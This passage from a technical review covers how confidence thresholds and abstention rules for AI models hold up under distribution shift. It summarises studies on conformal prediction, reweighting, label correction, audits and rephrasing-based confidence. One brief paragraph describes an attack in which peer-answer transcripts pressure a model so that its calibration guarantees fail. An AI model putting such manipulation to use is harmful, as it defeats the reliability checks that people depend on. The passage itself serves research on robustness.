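| 0.6B | Learned uncertainty score, certified | 5 of 27 | 37.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.6B | Conformal sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6 | 24.5 |
| 4B | Highest probability, certified | 5 of 27 | 55.5 | 7.7 |
| 4B | Learned uncertainty score, certified | 3 of 27 | 55.8 | 4.8 |
| 4B | Conformal sets | 9 of 27 | 73.8 | 12.1 |

The conformal results are the least surprising, because the method never promised a limit on errors among single answers.

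The learned score is a logistic regression that predicts errors from the highest probability, the gap between the two most likely options, the entropy of the probabilities and the number of options. It ranked answers within each environment about as well as the highest probability did. On the 0.6B model, the average area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.228 for the learned score and 0.229 for the highest probability. Yet when thresholds were certified on the same data, those set on the highest probability exceeded the target three times as often as those set on the learned score.

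Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability does not suit tasks with very different numbers of options. Suppose all right answers on one task score above 0.6 and all wrong answers score below it. On another task, the right answers score above 0.9 and the wrong answers score between 0.7 and 0.9. The AUROC is perfect on each task, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts every wrong answer on the second. This problem does not show up in ranking measures calculated separately for each task.

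The averages in the table also make cautious rules look better than they are, because a rule that answers nothing counts as having zero risk. The 0.6B model was right on only 19.2% of the banking messages and 38.2% of the tweets. Even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident in, 30% to 60% were wrong. In a further experiment with one of the seeds, the learned score's threshold met the target on both tasks by withholding every answer.

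The learned score was not always better than the highest probability. With a 5% target on the 4B model, it exceeded the target in 7 tests, compared with 6 for the highest probability. For Phi-4-mini, a model from another family that Saeed and colleagues did not fine-tune, a threshold on the highest probability never exceeded the 10% target.

#### No violations and almost no answers

The full SHIFT-JEV system adds two signals to the learned score. The first is how much probability the model puts on valid options. The second, used only with the small model, is whether the model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered. The system certifies its main threshold only on familiar tasks. With a 5% target, it had no violations in 27 tests on either model, but it answered none of the shifted inputs on the small model and 1.4% on the larger one.

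The calibration set was too small for a 5% target. The second half of the familiar data contained 400 cases, and the system answered between 60 and 350 of them, depending on the candidate threshold. With so few answers, a candidate could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%. In four of the six runs, no candidate passed. In another, the strictest candidate failed and ended the search, although looser ones would have passed. Only one run certified a threshold, and with it the system answered 17% of the familiar inputs.

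Combining the familiar data with the two extra tasks gave 700 cases for certification. With the simpler learned score, the small model then answered 20.2% of the shifted inputs and the larger one answered 50.5%, and they exceeded the 5% target in 4 and 7 tests, respectively. The earlier absence of violations was therefore due to abstaining.

#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The full system also checks for unfamiliar inputs by comparing the model's internal representation of each input with those of known inputs. When the distance is large, it applies a more cautious threshold, which is the stricter of one certified on the familiar tasks and one certified on the two extra tasks.

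This had little effect on the results. With a 10% target, the system exceeded the limit in 4 tests on the small model and 6 on the larger one, the same counts as when it used the familiar-task threshold for every input. The threshold from the extra tasks was rarely the stricter one, so the system usually applied the same threshold to unfamiliar inputs as before. It also missed changes to the answer options, because it measured distance from the question text alone.

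Unfamiliarity predicted errors poorly. A score based only on distance had an AUROC of 0.54 on the small model and 0.50 on the larger one. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and some exam questions that resembled familiar ones got confident wrong answers.

Applying the stricter threshold to every input produced fewer violations but reduced coverage. With a 10% target, violations fell from 4 to 3 on the small model and from 6 to 2 on the larger one, and the larger model's coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. With a 20% target, violations on the small model fell from 12 to 4, and its coverage fell from 67.2% to 56.8%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule while analysing their results, so it needs testing on other shifts.

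They also simulated streams of inputs that switched from familiar to shifted cases, with alarms that triggered the more cautious threshold. On the exam questions, with a 10% target, the learned score with a fixed threshold exceeded the target in 98% of streams on the small model and in all streams on the larger one. The full system with alarms reduced these shares to 44% and 84%. On the assistant requests, it raised the small model's share of streams over the target from 20% to 38%. Coverage fell from 14% to 5%, but the remaining answers were no safer.

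Some shifts don't show up in the model's confidence. When only the proportions of news topics changed, detectors based on confidence or distance flagged at most 1% of the shifts. A test that checked whether the model was choosing each label about as often as usual detected 95% of them on the small model and 99% on the larger one.

#### When no answer is right

In a tenth environment, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from each list, so every answer was wrong. With the learned score, the small model withheld only 35.8% of its answers and the larger model 17.2%. With the full system, they withheld 40.0% and 41.3%, though the larger model's figure ranged from 14% to 72% across seeds. As in the earlier example of the damaged parcel, these systems divide their probability among the available options even when all of them are wrong.

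Updating the model and certifying new thresholds did not fully solve the problem either. Saeed and colleagues trained the small model further on three of the new tasks, then certified each new threshold with 160 labelled cases. In the run they analysed, the system answered 44.5% of the assistant requests with a risk of 4.5%. It answered none of the banking messages and only five of 400 tweets, two of them wrongly. On the familiar tasks, its risk was now 11.6%, above the 10% target.

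### Adversarial questions, corrupted images and missing video

Tests on images had already suggested that thresholds transfer poorly. In *Appendix to Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023), Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% error rate on ordinary questions about images, then mixed in adversarial questions, which people had written to make existing models fail. The error rate stayed fairly close to the target on ordinary questions but rose well above it as the share of adversarial ones grew. When they scored the systems with a heavy penalty for wrong answers, every method scored below zero, and so worse than a system that never answered, once a third of the questions were adversarial.

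Dancette and colleagues also used VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from visually impaired smartphone users. VizWiz differs from the ordinary data much more than the adversarial questions do, but it was easier to handle. When half of the questions came from VizWiz, one of their systems could answer 9.3% of all questions at a 1% error rate with the best possible threshold, compared with 2.7% when half were adversarial. They attribute the higher coverage to VizWiz questions being easier to tell apart from ordinary ones.

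Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers under milder and more realistic shifts. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 photographs, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at increasing severity. They also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, with test images from a different hospital system than the training images. In both experiments, the selective classifier's accuracy fell further short of a perfect ranking's at the same coverage when the data shifted, and this gap grew with the severity of the corruption.

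These results compare accuracy at equal coverage, so they do not show how far a fixed threshold would miss its target. The gap can also grow because a model makes more errors, as in the earlier example with easy and hard cases. The experiments therefore show that abstention becomes less effective under these shifts, but not how much of the loss comes from worse scores.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, once with 15 to 18 frames from each video and once with 6. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and the mean fell only from 0.832 to 0.804.

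Despite this, the threshold met its error target. At a threshold of 0.71, selective risk was 9.4% with all the frames and 9.3% with six. The shift instead led to more deferrals, with coverage falling from 63.7% to 53.7%. Results were less uniform across the three question types, which had 100 questions each.

| Question type | Answered, all frames | Wrong | Answered, six frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
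| Why or how something happened | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Order of events | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Description | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |
| All | 191 | 18 | 161 | 15 |

With fewer frames, the model answered the same number of descriptive questions but made almost twice as many errors on them. The total number of errors didn't reveal this increase because the model made fewer errors on other questions. The counts are small enough that the increase could be due to chance.

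Removing two-thirds of the frames lowered the model's mean confidence by only about 3 points, and Ortiz concludes that its confidence does not track the available evidence. But the number of frames is a poor measure of evidence, as Ortiz acknowledges, because neighbouring frames often show the same thing. The error rate over all answers rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so the small fall in confidence was close to what good calibration would require.

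The probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters, which Ortiz collected with a separate prompt, support the conclusion better. With six frames spread over the whole video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.3%, while the mean probability of the chosen answer rose from 0.871 to 0.876. When all six frames came from the first half of the video, accuracy fell 5 points from the same baseline, to 77.3%, but the mean probability fell only 1 point, to 0.861.

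### How far the results generalize

The size of a miss depends heavily on which shift the researchers chose. Few organizations would set the threshold for a trivia assistant on mathematics problems, as Bakman and colleagues did in their most extreme test. Moving from search queries to trivia is more realistic, and in that test the errors of degree matrix and eccentricity hardly changed for Llama. Artificial shifts help researchers find causes, because they can change the frequency of a label or the order of the options and keep everything else fixed. But these shifts cannot show how often such changes occur in practice or how they combine. The new hospital in Camelyon17 is closer to a real deployment, since hospitals often buy models developed elsewhere.

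The models were also small or are now well behind the best available. With a threshold on the highest probability, moving from the 0.6B to the 4B model reduced violations of the 10% target from 15 to 5. But violations by the full SHIFT-JEV system rose from 4 to 6 as its coverage rose from 33.3% to 60.1%. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but its threshold may also accept more unfamiliar cases. These experiments don't show which effect is larger for current models.

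The 27 tests in SHIFT-JEV provide less evidence than 27 independent tests would, because all three seeds used the same questions. With the highest probability as the score, the small model exceeded the 10% target in five of the nine environments with every seed, so its 15 violations are closer to five separate findings than to fifteen. Chance in the test data can also push an observed risk just over the target, so the difference between 5 and 3 violations is less convincing than the difference between 15 and 5, which appeared with every seed.

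The studies also use different definitions of a miss. By Saeed and colleagues' measure, the video experiment would count as a success because the risk stayed below 10%. Ortiz treats the result as a failure because confidence fell much less than the number of frames did. For a clinic with a fixed number of reviewers, the 10-point drop in coverage could matter more than the risk or the confidence, because it would raise deferrals from 36% to 46% of cases.

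None of these experiments followed a threshold in a deployed system. Saeed and colleagues leave naturally occurring shifts in production to future work. A study of those shifts would have to record coverage over time and check a random sample of the accepted answers.

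## Can a threshold be repaired for new inputs?

How well a developer can repair a threshold depends mostly on what they know about the new inputs. Before the system is deployed, they may know only that some questions will be unfamiliar. Later they may have a batch of unlabeled inputs, or the money to label a few of them. They can also replace the confidence score with one that better ranks answers to the new inputs.

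### Preparing for a shift in advance

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested whether examples from one unfamiliar domain prepare a system for another. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, to find the answers in given passages. They used five other question sets as the unfamiliar domains. In each experiment, they had a small labelled sample from one of these five sets and tested the system on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from another of the five. The results are averages over all 20 pairs.

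The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of the questions in each of the other sets, so deferring every unfamiliar question would have discarded many right answers. But a single threshold treats answers with the same probability alike, even though an answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the known outside domain.

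| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy (%) | Coverage at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| The same, with the known domain added to the model's own training | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9 | 66.6 |

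The outside data helped, but at 80% accuracy about two-thirds of the gain came from having a calibrator at all. Even the best calibrator closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect ranking. These figures use the best threshold for each test set, which nobody would know in advance. They show that the calibrator made scores for familiar and unfamiliar questions more comparable, but they don't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would have given 80% accuracy.

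The method assumes that errors in the known domain resemble those in the new one. The gains were largest between TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages. No other set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. When Kamath and colleagues removed passage length from the features, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. The calibrator may partly have learned to recognize a domain by the length of its passages, which would not help with a new domain whose passages are about as long as SQuAD's. An API user can train a calibrator too, but needs other features if the API returns no probabilities.

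### Reweighting old cases

With a batch of unlabelled new inputs, one can estimate the density ratio described earlier and give more weight to the old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. The usual way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, that input's weight is $0.8/0.2=4$. If it was trained on twice as many old inputs as new ones, the same 80% would give a weight of 8.

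Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used such weights in conformal prediction. Instead of counting every calibration score equally, the weighted method gives calibration case $i$ and the new case $x$ these shares of the total:

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{\text{new}}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)}.$$

The new case has no known right answer, so the method treats its score as infinitely bad. For a 90% target, it then sets the cut-off at the weighted 90th percentile of the scores.

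One test of this method used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. The method predicts a range of values, and the target was for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. Without shift, 90.2% did, but with shift only 82.2% did. Weighting raised coverage under shift to 90.8%, but the experiment used the true weights, which in practice one has to estimate.

The results also varied more from trial to trial, because a few heavily weighted cases did most of the work. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

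$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the earlier example with 400 calibration cases, the 360 easy ones each have a weight of 0.56 and the 40 hard ones each have a weight of 5, which gives an effective size of 144. If only 4 of the 400 had been hard, each hard case would have a weight of 50 and the effective size would be 16. For comparison, certifying a 5% risk takes at least 45 answers, even if all of them are correct.

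With those weights, a new hard case would have 50/450, or 11%, of the total weight. A 90% target allows at most 10%, so the cut-off becomes infinite and the method returns every possible answer. A system that answers only when the method returns a single answer would defer every hard case.

#### Language models

Weights are harder to estimate for text because prompts can differ in so many ways. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and trains the old-or-new classifier on these embeddings. It also replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that an extreme prompt cannot make its own cut-off infinite.

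One study tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of its 90% coverage target on some pairs of subjects for every model, and for several models it fell short on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest. It also made the prediction sets modestly larger, so a system that answers only when the set contains a single answer would probably defer more often.

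An API user can apply this method, since the embedding and the classifier run outside the model. The experiments used the model's probabilities to score answers, but Lin and colleagues note that the method can use any score for how badly an answer fits. The method fails when prompts with similar embeddings have very different scores.

#### From prediction sets to a decision to answer

A guarantee for prediction sets does not limit errors among single answers, so *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) applies the weights to the decision to answer. It gives each new case a number $E$, called an e-value, constructed so that the average of $L\times E$ is at most 1, where $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The system answers only when $E\ge1/\alpha$. Every wrong answer it gives therefore has $\alpha LE\ge1$, so the share of cases answered wrongly cannot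 exceed the average of $\alpha LE$, which is at most $\alpha$. This limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, not selective risk.

Estimated weights make every such guarantee harder to obtain. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a certificate for both risk and minimum coverage first succeeded with a sample of 4,096 when the weights were known and 524,288 when they were estimated, although some of the difference came from other changes to the procedure.

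They also tested the certificate on a real shift, from SQuAD to the news articles of NewsQA, with a risk limit of 10% and a minimum coverage of 60%. It approved no threshold in any of the 1,000 runs for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test labels later suggested that this was correct, since at a 10% risk Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek 21%. A simpler method that made no allowance for error in its estimates approved a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, and the average selective risk in those runs was 27.8%.

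One response to extreme weights is to cap them. The margin for chance error in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a cap makes the estimate more stable. But it also makes the weighted old cases resemble the new ones less closely. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, compensate by raising the target by a small amount that they estimate from the data.

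No weighting helps if the model starts to answer the same questions differently. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), an attacker pressures the model by showing it a transcript of its peers' answers. The questions are the same as at calibration, so every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. Treating the transcript as part of the input doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can change it after seeing the defender's estimates. API users face the same problem without an attacker when a vendor updates a model. Their questions stay the same, so the weights don't show that the answers have changed.

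### Correcting for new label frequencies

Under label shift, where only the frequency of each label changes, one can correct the model's probabilities directly. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, combine this correction with abstention. If $p(y)$ is the old frequency of label $y$ and $q(y)$ the new one, Bayes' rule gives

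$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,q(y)/p(y)}{\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,q(k)/p(k)}.$$

Suppose pneumonia rises from 5% to 20% of a hospital's scans, and the model gives one scan a 10% chance of showing it. Multiplying each probability by the change in how common that diagnosis is gives $0.10\times0.20/0.05=0.40$ for pneumonia and $0.90\times0.80/0.95=0.76$ for no pneumonia, so the corrected chance of pneumonia is $0.40/(0.40+0.76)$, or about 35%. With a threshold of 0.90, the system would have called this patient healthy before and now defers. A scan with an 80% chance of pneumonia goes up to 95%, so the system now answers instead of deferring. Under Chow's rule, the threshold stays at 0.90 as long as the costs of errors and deferrals have not changed.

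The new frequencies are usually unknown, but a method Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 estimates them from unlabelled inputs. Starting from the old frequencies, it corrects the probabilities, averages them over the new batch to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the correction tended to improve several abstention rules. The exception was the method from *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which searches old validation data for the best threshold for each class. Those thresholds may not be the best once the frequencies change.

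Reweighting the inputs assumes that a given scan is as likely to show pneumonia as before, which is false during an epidemic. This label correction instead assumes that pneumonia still looks the same, which is false if a new strain causes different symptoms. Unlabelled scans alone may not reveal which assumption is wrong. The label correction also needs a calibrated probability for every option, so it suits classifiers better than a chatbot that returns only text. It cannot account for a class that the model has no label for.

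### Using a few new labels

One way to repair a threshold is to label a random sample of the new inputs and run the certification procedure again. This requires no assumption about what changed, only that the inputs, the model and the right answers don't change again. It also works through an API. The main drawback is the labelling, which can take hundreds of cases and is wasted if the score no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones.

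Labelled questions from the new domain can also improve the answering model. Kamath and colleagues got better results by training the model on them than by training a calibrator. The area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.164 for the retrained model and 0.179 for the calibrator.

*ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) examines which cases to label when the budget is small. Labelling the cases the model was least certain about made it more accurate but left it overconfident, so it accepted wrong answers. Labelling as varied a set as possible avoided the overconfidence, but accuracy stayed low and the system had to defer more. The ASPEST method averages several versions of the model saved during training, then trains it further on its own combined predictions. In one test, a model trained on handwritten digits read house numbers from photographs. With 100 labels, the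 area under the accuracy-coverage curve, where higher is better, rose from 79.4% to 88.8%.

This changes the model's weights, so most API customers cannot use it. The chosen cases are also not a random sample, so simply counting their errors cannot certify the new threshold. Certifying the threshold requires a separate set of labels.

#### Adjusting after every case

If the right answer becomes known soon after each case, the cut-off can change continually. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from a target miss rate $\alpha$ and use a working rate $\alpha_t$ to set the cut-off for case $t$. They then update it:

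$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.10$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001. The rate therefore holds steady when there are nine successes for every miss.

This works under any shift, because once $\alpha_t$ falls below zero the method returns every possible answer and cannot miss. The working rate so stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates shows that, over $T$ cases, the miss rate differs from the target by $|\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1|/(\gamma T)$. If the working rate starts at 0.10, the difference is at most 0.91 percentage points after 10,000 cases, but it could be as much as 9.1 points after 1,000.

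*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream. Overcautious sets in one week can offset many misses in the week before. An API user can run the updates, but a sudden shift can cause harm before the cut-off adjusts, and late feedback makes this worse.

### Why some answered cases need an audit

Deferral provides labels only for the deferred cases, so a clinician who reviews just those cases learns nothing about errors in the answers the system gave. Error rates in the two groups can differ widely. The diagnostic agent, for example, was wrong on 17.6% of the cases below its threshold and 1.1% of those above it.

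Suppose an automatic rule tightened that agent's threshold whenever the error rate in its feedback exceeded 10%. If the feedback came only from deferred cases, the measured error rate would be 17.6%, and the rule would make the agent defer more. The deferred cases would always include at least 49 errors, so the rule would keep tightening the threshold at least until the agent deferred 490 of the 551 cases. If the rule instead counted every unreviewed answer as right, it would undercount errors and could loosen the threshold while the answers got worse.

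A random audit of answered cases avoids both mistakes. At the clinic that answers 800 cases a day, a shift raised daily errors from about 30 to 88. If reviewers checked 5% of the answers, or 40 a day, they would find about 22 errors in five days, compared with about 8 before the shift. But this would use a fifth of the clinic's 200 daily review slots. Checking only the answers just above the threshold would use fewer slots, but it would miss confident errors such as the misclassified tumours in the earlier example.

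The audit rate can vary between groups if the clinic records it. An audited case that had a 5% chance of being audited counts as 20 cases, and a deferred case, which someone always reviews, counts as one. With these weights, the clinic can estimate the risk at other thresholds. It needs only the audited answers for a stricter threshold, but also needs the labels from deferred cases for a looser one.

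*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) labels a random sample from a window of recent inputs to maintain a running upper limit on selective risk. It estimates wrong answers as a share of all inputs in the window, counting deferred cases as zero. Dividing that share by coverage, which the operator knows without labels, gives the selective risk. If the upper limit on the share is 4% and coverage is 80%, selective risk is at most 5%. The limit stays valid however often the operator checks it, so the operator can stop labelling as soon as it is low enough. But it applies only to the recent window, so the risk can still exceed it if the inputs change later.

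### Changing the score instead

Unfamiliarity was a poor guide to errors in SHIFT-JEV. *Know When to Abstain* compares each input with past successes and failures instead. Its ideal score is the likelihood ratio

$$s(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

where $p_c$ describes the inputs that the model gets right and $p_w$ those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other score lets through fewer wrong answers while withholding the same share of right ones.

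The true ratio is unknown, so one of the proposed selectors approximates it by measuring the distance from an image's internal representation to those of training images that the model classified correctly and to those of images it misclassified. The tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet photographs, both alone and mixed with sketches, corrupted images and other variants.

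| Score | Mean area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|
| Distance to familiar images | 0.098 |
| Highest probability | 0.084 |
| Distance to right minus distance to wrong | 0.059 |
| Gap between the two highest raw outputs | 0.057 |
| The last two combined | 0.050 |

The distance score improved a great deal when it compared successes with failures, but the gap between two raw outputs did slightly better and needed no labelled examples. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve only from 0.139 to 0.136. These areas summarise the whole curve, so they do not give the coverage at any particular risk.

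The likelihood ratio doesn't remove the need to choose a new threshold. If a model is right on 80% of inputs, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 9 raises them to 36 to 1, or a 97% chance of being right. If accuracy falls to 50%, the same ratio gives only a 90% chance. The distance score also assumes that the old successes and failures resemble the new ones. All of these scores need the model's internal features or raw outputs, so an API user who sees only text can't use them.

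#### Checking visual evidence

*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) presents a confidence score that works with proprietary models. The answering model zooms in on parts of an image before answering a question about the image. A small separate model then reads the question, the image, the reasoning, the crops and the answer. It estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crops show the relevant part of the image, and whether they support the answer. The confidence score is the sum of these three estimates, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively.

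This selector was trained on the answers of an open model, Pixel-Reasoner, and applied unchanged to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. The table compares its coverage with that of a selector of the same size that also received the crops but was trained only on whether answers were right.

| Benchmark | Allowed risk (%) | o3, correctness only (%) | o3, SIEVES (%) | Gemini, correctness only (%) | Gemini, SIEVES (%) |
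|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (fine detail) | 5 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 40.7 | 95.0 |
| HR-Bench-8k (high-resolution photographs) | 1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (including diagrams and tables) | 5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind users) | 20 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| AdVQA (adversarial questions) | 10 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 33.3 |

SIEVES did better in every comparison, but coverage was still mostly low. On VizWiz, with one error allowed in every five answers, it would have left about nine in ten questions to a human. The 95.0% for Gemini is less impressive because the model already answered 94.3% of those questions correctly.

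An API user can apply SIEVES if the answering model can return image crops. Generating and checking one answer costs about a fifth as much as sampling five answers and measuring their agreement. SIEVES can't check an answer that depends on knowledge not shown in the image, and a wrong answer can still come with a relevant crop.

The coverages in the table use the best threshold for each benchmark. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also chose one threshold on separate data and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on all five benchmarks. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −2 for a wrong answer. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions and the correctness-only selector averaged 6.6. Based on o3's accuracies, answering every question would have averaged about 7.5.

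The fixed threshold was far too strict where o3 did well. On HR-Bench-8k, o3 was right on 82% of questions, so answering all of them would have scored 46, while SIEVES scored 17.9. If the answers SIEVES accepted were at least as accurate as o3's average, it must have withheld answers to at least about 60% of the questions. On VizWiz, where o3 was right less than half the time, answering everything would have scored −59, while SIEVES scored 6.3.

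## How do rephrasings reveal uncertainty through an API?

Many of the scores described so far are calculated from the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. An API can return these as token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of each word or word fragment in the output. But customers can no longer get them for several of the newest reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

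### What the providers still return

The September entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) says the model does not support log-probabilities or custom values for temperature and top-p. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses the most likely token, and higher values make it choose unlikely tokens more often. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove the same settings from requests to the models released in November.

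According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the restriction applies to the rest of the GPT-6 family whenever reasoning is on. Customers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the probabilities would then describe the model's answers without reasoning.

Anthropic rejects requests to Claude Opus 5 that change temperature, top-p or top-k (another limit on the choice of tokens) from their defaults. It charges for the model's reasoning but omits its text from the response unless the customer asks for a summary. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same three settings as unsupported for Claude Sonnet 5.

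Customers of these models therefore have to judge an answer mostly from what the model writes. They can ask for a stated confidence, which was far too high in the experiments with payoffs, or ask again and see whether the answer changes. Log-probabilities would be hard to interpret for a reasoning model anyway, because once its reasoning has concluded that a dose should be 50 mg, the model will probably give the final "50" a probability close to 1, however weak the reasoning was.

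### The procedure

1. Ask the question and keep the answer, $a_0$.
2. Have a model write $k$ rewordings of the question.
3. Ask each rewording in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence the new ones. This gives the answers $a_1,\dots,a_k$.
4. Decide which of these match $a_0$.
5. Report the share that match:

$$s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_i\text{ matches }a_0].$$

With five rewordings and a threshold of 0.8, the system returns $a_0$ if at least four of the new answers match it, and otherwise defers.

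*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) uses a variant with ten rewordings. It returns the most common answer among them and uses that answer's share as the confidence score. Suppose the first answer is Paris, and five rewordings then give Athens four times and Paris once. The procedure above gives Paris a score of 0.2 and defers, while the variant returns Athens with a score of 0.8. Because the variant can replace the first answer, it can change the model's accuracy, and in the paper's tests it usually lowered accuracy. The procedure above doesn't change any answers and affects only which ones the system returns.

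### Four ways to reword a question

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of rewording on multiple-choice science questions. A separate copy of the answering model wrote the rewordings, following an instruction and one example. The researchers hid the answer options from this copy so that the options could not bias the new wording, then put them back unchanged. The table shows how Mistral-7B, a small open model, reworded "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?"

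| Kind | What changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | Synonyms replace some words | "Part of the digestive system" becomes "region of the gastrointestinal tract" |
| Rephrase | The sentence structure changes too | The question now asks in what region food goes through its first chemical transformations |
| Paraphrase | The model rebuilds the whole question | The question now asks both when the change occurs and which section is responsible |
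| Expansion | The model adds context and detail | A long introduction about digestion leads to a question about which organ starts the process "through enzyme secretion" |

The right answer is saliva in the mouth. Two of the wrong options begin with "enzymes", so the expanded version could lead a model to choose one of them. Another model, Llama-2-13B, expanded the same question into one about which part has the most influence on breaking down food, which could have a different answer. If the answering model changes its answer after such an expansion, it may be answering a different question. Expansion and synonyms still gave the best scores overall.

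One could check that each rewording keeps the original meaning before using it. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool from IBM Research with 68 kinds of edit. Tran used a language model to check whether 313 edited texts still meant the same as the originals. By this check, the meaning survived every change to formatting and every addition of spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the text, but it survived 74% of edits to individual words, such as typos and synonyms.

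The judge made mistakes too. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Automatic checks can filter out some bad rewordings, but a developer should still read a sample.

### Questions generated from the answer

In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) developed a version for questions about images, which generates the rewordings from the model's answer. The black-box model first answers the user's question. A second model receives the image and this answer, but not the original question, and writes a question that the answer would fit. The black-box model then answers the new question about the same image. The algorithm repeats the last two steps $k$ times and reports how often the black-box model gives its first answer again.

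The question generator can be much smaller than the model it tests. Khan and Fu trained one with about 200 million parameters on an existing set of images, questions and answers, and used it to test an answering model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it without access to the larger model or labels for that model's answers.

Because the generator never sees the original question, many of its "rephrasings" ask something else. For a photograph with the question "What type of food are the people eating?" and the answer "big sandwich", it produced "what is the woman eating?" but also "why are the people hungry?" When the original question asked what an object was and the answer was "scissors", it generated "what are the scissors being used for?" A model could correctly answer "cutting paper", but the algorithm would count that as disagreeing with "scissors".

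Khan and Fu still found that more consistent answers were more often right. Their method generates new questions from the model's answer and checks whether the model gives the same answer to them. They argue that these questions don't have to mean the same thing as the original, as long as they share its answer. For example, a model that identifies a bicycle when asked what some boys are pushing up a ramp should also identify one when asked what a boy is riding.

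The round trip can also preserve an error. When the answer for a surfing photograph was "unicorns", the generator asked "what animals are in the water?" and "what animals are painted on the surfboard?" Both questions assume that there are animals. The black-box model might still expose the error by answering "none", but the wording makes it more likely to name an animal.

### Why an uncertain answer flips

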